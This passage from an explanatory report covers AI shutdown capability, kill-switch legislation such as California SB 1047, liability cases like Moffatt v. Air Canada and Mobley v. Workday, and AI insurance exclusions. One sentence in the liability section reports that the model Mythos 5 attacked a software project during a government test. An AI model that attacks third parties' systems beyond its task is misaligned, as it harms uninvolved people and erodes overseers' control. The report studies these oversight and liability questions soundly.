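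The shop also needs a fallback that can handle the work. If the agent deals with 2,000 complaints a day and the human team can deal with 300, the team will need nearly a week to clear the complaints from a one-day shutdown. The shop could pay small refunds automatically under a simple rule, so that staff read only the larger claims. An older version of the agent is a poor fallback unless the shop has tested it recently. Knight's failed repair put its servers back on old code that nobody had tested since 2005.

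Finally, staff have to rehearse the shutdown and time it from when the trigger is reached until the last payment stops. The OCC's framework for US banks includes such tests among its resilience components. Some rehearsals should take place at night or while the usual manager is away. Staff should also practise the restart. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and one of its trading desks went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

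### When stopping causes harm

Disconnecting Knight from the market would have been safe for almost everyone, but a driverless car that stops in the middle of a junction can endanger its passengers and other road users.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a taxi also asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited in place for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

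Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some of them to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help.

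After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the trouble at dark junctions. Still, one resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves.

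Waiting for an answer was cautious for each car, but it worked badly when hundreds of cars depended on the same remote workers, because a small excess of requests is enough to block junctions across a city. If the workers can answer 40 requests a minute and 45 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the next one will wait almost four minutes.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. This is difficult if the company's system treats every car separately. A company with a large fleet therefore needs a plan for stopping the whole fleet, including where the cars will go.

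Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, which should shorten the time to detect a problem. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes are sensible, but it will take another large power cut or a realistic drill to show that they work.

The exposure formula needs a second part for systems like these:

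total harm = exposure + (rate of harm while stopped × time until the fallback takes over)

Suppose a faulty AI program that dispatches ambulances delays one ambulance an hour. If the city switches the program off immediately, ten ambulances an hour will be delayed for the two hours it takes to call in human dispatchers, or 20 in all. If the city leaves it running until the dispatchers arrive, only two will be delayed. The city should bring in the dispatchers first, unless the fault suddenly gets much worse.

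### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The duty applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

For the invented company that sells a CV-ranking program, a safe state is fairly easy to define. The program stops ranking, keeps the applications and passes them to recruiters. Stopping it does not help applicants it has already rejected, so the employer would have to find those decisions in the logs and review them.

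Article 14 does not set a time limit for stopping a system or require anyone to rehearse a shutdown. The developer must provide the stop button, and the employer must provide competent people to use it. The developer could meet its duty with a button that works in two seconds even if the employer's only trained supervisor is on holiday. The employer could avoid this by naming a deputy and adding a timed shutdown drill to its procedures.

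### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In 2024, California came close to requiring a shutdown capability for the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself, and all copies and modified versions under the developer's control.

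The developer would also have had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would order a shutdown, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down a customer's training or use of models. The bill would have required a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2026, but it did not define "promptly" or require a drill.

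The most heated argument was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared someone could delete it. She thought this "kill switch" would devastate open-source work and harm students and university researchers, who depend on open models.

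Yoshua Bengio (2024), another leading AI researcher, replied that the duty applied only to models under the developer's control and that legislators had added this limit so that open-source developers could comply. The office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, helped arrange Bengio's article, but the text the legislature passed supports Bengio on this point. It would not have required a developer to delete a copy on a student's computer.

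The exception answers much of Li's objection but leaves a gap. If a criminal downloads an open model, the developer's switch cannot stop that copy. The duty on computing clusters might have allowed someone to stop a copy running on a very large rented cluster, but not one on the criminal's own machines. The law professor Mark Lemley says in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers cannot track every change to their code or ensure that an off switch still works. In practice, the last chance to stop these models everywhere is before their weights are released.

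Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The message did not discuss the shutdown duty.

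The exposure formula supports part of Newsom's case, because the rate of harm depends on what a system can do where it is used. A cheap model that controls payments may need to be stopped faster than an expensive one that drafts advertisements. But this is a reason to extend the shutdown duty to more systems, and only a weak reason to exempt the largest models, whose developers can most easily afford to comply.

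In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea, ordering state agencies to recommend emergency shutoff mechanisms for frontier models by 16 November, according to Mills (2026), in *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*. In Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

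A government shutdown order would leave the decision to someone who does not profit from keeping the model running, but it would affect every organisation that relies on the model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The option to slow or suspend a model could help, because officials could block a dangerous function while hospitals kept using the others.

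### How quickly organisations think they could stop

Most organisations do not seem ready to stop their AI quickly. ISACA (2026) surveyed more than 3,400 professionals in fields such as IT audit, cybersecurity and privacy. When asked how fast their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7% thought longer. In ISACA's separate results for Europe, 59% did not know and 21% thought their organisation could do it within half an hour.

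ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI, and one in five did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

These answers do not measure how long a shutdown would take. A privacy specialist may not know the figure even if the operations team practises every month, and those who answered "within an hour" may never have tried it. ISACA also sells training and qualifications in AI risk, so it benefits from showing that organisations are unprepared. Still, it is worrying that more than half of these people, whose work involves security and control, could not give even a rough answer.

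An hour can also be too long. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop its orders, so it would have been among the 32% who gave the most reassuring answer. An hour may be fast enough for a CV-ranking program that employers use once a week, but at Knight's average rate of loss, an hour would have cost more than $600 million. Each organisation should decide how much harm it could bear, divide that by the system's likely rate of harm, and run a drill to check whether staff can stop the system within the resulting time. If the shop's refund agent could lose $2,000 a minute and the shop can afford to lose $30,000, its staff have 15 minutes to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the payments.

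## Insurance and liability review

Shutting down an AI system quickly limits further damage, but someone still has to pay for the harm already done. If the system harms customers or other people, the deployer, the developer or both may be legally liable, and contracts and insurance can then shift the cost.

In an insurance and liability review, lawyers ask who could sue and under which law, and read the contracts to see how much the vendor has agreed to pay. The insurance manager checks which policies would respond, up to what limit and with what exclusions. The organisation has to bear the rest:

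uninsured loss = total loss − payment from the vendor − payment from insurers

Suppose the invented bank's language model misreads tax returns, the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 firms, and the firms sue. Settlements of $4,000 each and legal costs of $1 million come to $5 million. The bank pays the model's vendor $300,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months of fees, which American Banker describes as the usual cap. The bank's professional liability policy has a $500,000 deductible and a $3 million limit. The vendor pays $300,000 and the insurer pays $3 million, so the bank pays the remaining $1.7 million. If the policy excludes AI, the bank pays $4.7 million.

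A bank that could not afford this might buy more insurance or negotiate a higher cap on the vendor's liability. A higher cap helps only if the vendor has the money, and a start-up that promises $20 million may go bankrupt before paying it.

The law seldom requires this review. The AI Act requires notified bodies, but not developers or deployers, to carry liability insurance, and the seven minimum practices for US agencies do not include insurance. The organisation's own rules usually determine whether a gap in insurance cover can stop a launch.

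### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page that said customers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not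 have to check one part against another.

Business Law Today, a legal publication, points out that the Air Canada chatbot ruling came from a tribunal, not a court. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline had offered no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal did not hold companies liable for every chatbot error. A company with good test records would have had more evidence for its defence, so a validation report can be useful in court as well as before launch.

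The sum was small because only one person sued. If the chatbot had given 10,000 customers the same answer and each had lost as much as Moffatt, the damages would have been about C$6.5 million.

### Mobley v. Workday

Responsibility is harder to assign when an employer uses a vendor's software to reject people than when a company runs its own chatbot for its customers, as Air Canada did. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the leading US case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

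US employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could plausibly be an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to its software. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of its purpose. In May 2025, she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective. More than 15,000 people have joined it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

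The judge also limited the vendor's responsibility, as *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. The collective therefore covers only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features, and excludes those an employer screened on its own criteria. An employer that buys screening software should record which features it switched on and why, because those settings may determine who is liable.

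The latest rulings concern evidence. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and in July it found that Workday did not possess the data, which is stored in password-protected accounts that Workday may not freely access. The court also allowed Workday to keep its bias tests of one tool confidential. It held that the tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice.

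An employer therefore cannot rely on the vendor's tests to defend its decisions. The ruling also gives vendors a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers. A vendor can still fix any problems the tests find, but customers, auditors and insurers may never see the results. Employers could ask for a separate test, with a contractual right to the report, before they sign.

The court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the applicants' request for a full class action and asked the court to break up the age collective. The company describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". The court will hear the class request on 9 March 2027.

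### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

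Proving a defect in an AI system can be very difficult for an outsider, so the directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. A company facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence, and if it does not, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

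A developer that skips a control could therefore face a lawsuit as well as a fine. But the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so for now claimants have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect came from a software update under their control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. They can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A contract cannot limit what they owe the injured person.

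The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. A patient could claim if a faulty mammography system missed a cancer and the delay caused harm. A job applicant rejected by a biased program or a bakery refused a loan could not claim. Many of the uses that the AI Act calls high-risk mainly cause harms that the directive does not cover.

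A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped more of these people. It covered claims based on someone's fault, and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Rejected applicants can still bring discrimination claims, but often without this help in proving them.

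In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

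Mythos 5 attacked a software project during a government test, which shows why liability rules could be hard to apply. The project's maintainer had no contract with anyone involved. Anthropic had built the model, but the UK's AI Security Institute was running it. A law that makes the developer pay gives the victim someone to sue, but it would also have to specify whether the developer can recover part of the money from whoever ran the model.

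### Policies that exclude AI

In the past, most insurance policies did not mention AI. A policy that covered a type of loss could also cover that loss when AI caused it, which Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls "silent AI". For example, according to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches, and technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover software failures.

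In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording in the United States, gave insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as libel. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) also describes a much broader "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley:

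| Exclusion | Policies | Losses removed |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
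| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary | Use or development of any AI, failure to spot AI content from others, and AI policies and procedures |

The hypothetical bank would lose little cover from the Verisk forms, because general liability insurance does not normally pay for wrongly refused loans. Berkley's exclusion could remove the professional cover that the bank relies on. The exclusion also extends to a company's policies and procedures for AI, so it might apply if shareholders sued the directors over poor controls.

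The Verisk wording is open to argument. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code. The bank's language model clearly fits. An insurer might argue that a loan model's score is also a "response", although the form's title suggests otherwise. The phrase "arising out of" is also vague. If a shop assistant follows AI-written cleaning instructions and the fumes injure a customer, the injury results from both the AI's mistake and the assistant's. US courts often read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour, but many also read "arising out of" broadly, which favours the insurer.

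Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse to insure some clients at all. The insurance broker Marsh wants a narrower approach. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A colleague added that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Marsh has an interest in this view because it earns money by finding cover for clients, but the cleaning example supports the view.

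In July, Lam did not know how many insurers had adopted the AI exclusions. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. An insurer can add an exclusion when a policy renews, months after the customer has launched its system, so the insurance manager should repeat the review at each renewal and ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether the policy covers that system.

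The rising number of lawsuits partly explains insurers' caution. AI-related suits grew 137% from 2024 to 2025, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. However, 23% of the cases were patent and copyright claims, which often concern how developers build and train models. Better validation by a hospital or bank would not prevent those claims.

### Why insurers fear correlated losses

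Insurers can cope with frequent losses if they can predict the total. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with an independent 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a given year. It expects ten claims, and the standard deviation is:

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

The insurer would receive more than 20 claims in only about one or two years out of 1,000. It would be fairly safe if it charged each client $1,000 to cover the average loss and kept another $1 million in reserve.

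Now suppose all the clients use the same AI model, which fails once in a century and harms every client when it does. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer has no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. It needs $100 million for that year. If each dollar in reserve costs the insurer 8 cents a year, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent failures | One shared model |
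|---|---|---|
| Average claims a year | 10 | 10 |
| Premiums to cover average losses | $1 million | $1 million |
| Extra reserve | $1 million | $99 million |
| Yearly cost of the reserve | $80,000 | $7.9 million |
| Premium per client, before other costs | $1,080 | $8,920 |

The same average loss costs more than eight times as much to insure. Clients may refuse to pay that, and an insurer that charges only $1,080 will go bankrupt when the model fails. The insurer can instead limit its total payout, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or exclude the risk. It can also spread its clients over different models. With ten models that fail independently and 100 clients on each, the insurer would need about $20 million to keep its yearly chance of bankruptcy to roughly 1 in 10,000. But the models may not fail independently if their developers used similar data and methods.

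Even a failure at one manufacturer can lead to thousands of identical claims, as in Lyons's example of an AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products.

Insurers also have too little history to estimate the yearly chance of such a failure. If the true chance were 10% instead of 1%, an insurer would still have a 59% chance of seeing no failure in five years (0.9⁵). Doyle said in October that AI claims had been very limited so far, which is reassuring about small, independent errors but is weak evidence about the chance of a rare failure that affects everyone.

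### Cover that depends on testing

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI and test the system before they agree to cover it. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered performance cover under the name aiSure since 2018. A developer promises its customer a certain level of performance, Munich Re assesses the system, and the insurance helps pay the customer if the system falls short.

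In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. It covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when assessed and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay. If the chatbot had scored 85% from the start, its performance would not have declined, so this kind of policy may not cover a weakness that Armilla found and accepted in its first assessment.

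The performance measure in the contract matters as much as the guaranteed percentage. Epic's first sepsis model scored at least 0.76 under Epic's definition of sepsis but 0.63 at Michigan. Before paying a premium for a policy that guaranteed 0.75, a hospital would have wanted to know whose definition the insurer would use.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. An outside auditor checks the developer's safeguards, testers attack the agent, and a developer that meets the standard can seek insurance for the agent. An insurer that relies on a bad test may have to pay claims, so it has more reason to want an accurate result than bias auditors in New York, who lose nothing if a tool they approved turns out to be unfair. But the start-up also wants developers to adopt its standard and buy insurance, which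 gives it a reason not to make the test too hard.

Doctronic, which uses AI to renew prescriptions under a state pilot in Utah, says it obtained a malpractice policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. The policy matters to patients because a young company may not have enough money to compensate them. It does not show that the AI is safe, since an insurer can accept a risky client by charging more or setting a low coverage limit. Physicians' reviews of the AI's early prescriptions are better evidence of whether it is safe.

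### Whether insurers act as private regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can often regulate safety at least as well as governments. Insurers can charge careless clients more, require precautions and refuse to cover the worst risks. They see claims from many clients and lose money if they misjudge the risks. For AI, this could work where regulators lack staff or legal powers. An insurer could refuse to cover the shop's refund agent until staff had completed a timed shutdown drill, although no law requires one.

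Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have neither the information nor the incentives to reduce their clients' risks much. If an insurer pays for research into safer AI, competitors may copy the results. A client that an insurer has helped to improve can buy a cheaper policy elsewhere the next year. Insurers often find it easier to raise the price or exclude the risk. An insurer whose policy pays at most $3 million also has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $10 million or $10 billion.

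Insurance against cyberattacks offers the closest test. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore reviewed the research in 2020 and found that cyber insurance was a weak form of governance. Insurers rarely wrote basic security measures into their contracts, and their discounts gave clients only a small incentive to improve their security. A 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

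After heavy ransomware losses, insurers raised prices and asked more clients to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Their checks could still be superficial. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a client's policy after a ransomware attack, alleging that the client had said it used this protection widely when it had protected only its firewall this way. Travelers had relied on the client's answers and found the problem only after the attack.

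There is some evidence that the right precautions help. In 2023, Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, compared clients' answers about security with their later claims. Organisations that had "hardened" their computers, for example by removing unnecessary functions, were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident. This suggests that insurers could learn what to require, although organisations that harden their computers may be careful in other ways too. The comparison does not show that buying insurance made anyone safer. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that worldwide ransomware payments fell in 2022 but passed $1 billion in 2023, so stricter insurance did not bring a lasting fall.

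Lawyers made it harder for insurers to learn which precautions had failed in cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Woods reported in 2023 that lawyers often told investigators not to put their findings or recommendations in writing, for fear that opponents would use them in court. The same could happen with AI if vendors route their tests through lawyers, as Workday did.

Insurers cannot simply reuse their cyber questionnaires for AI systems. Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents. Her company provides data to insurers and benefits from this claim, but the claim is plausible because a firewall does not stop a hiring program from ranking people unfairly.

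Insurers are most likely to improve safety where failures are common, independent and easy to measure, such as wrong refunds or misread invoices, because they would soon have enough claims to see which controls work. They are much less suited to regulating a rare failure of a model that thousands of clients share, because they have little data on it and good reason to exclude it from coverage.

An insurer could test whether a pre-launch assessment reduces claims by offering one free to a random half of its new clients and comparing the two groups. If the assessment cut the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, the insurer would need about 2,300 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Few insurers will have that many AI clients, so several would have to pool their results. They would also need clients who use different models, since a failure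 in one shared model could cause enough claims at once to hide the assessment's effect.
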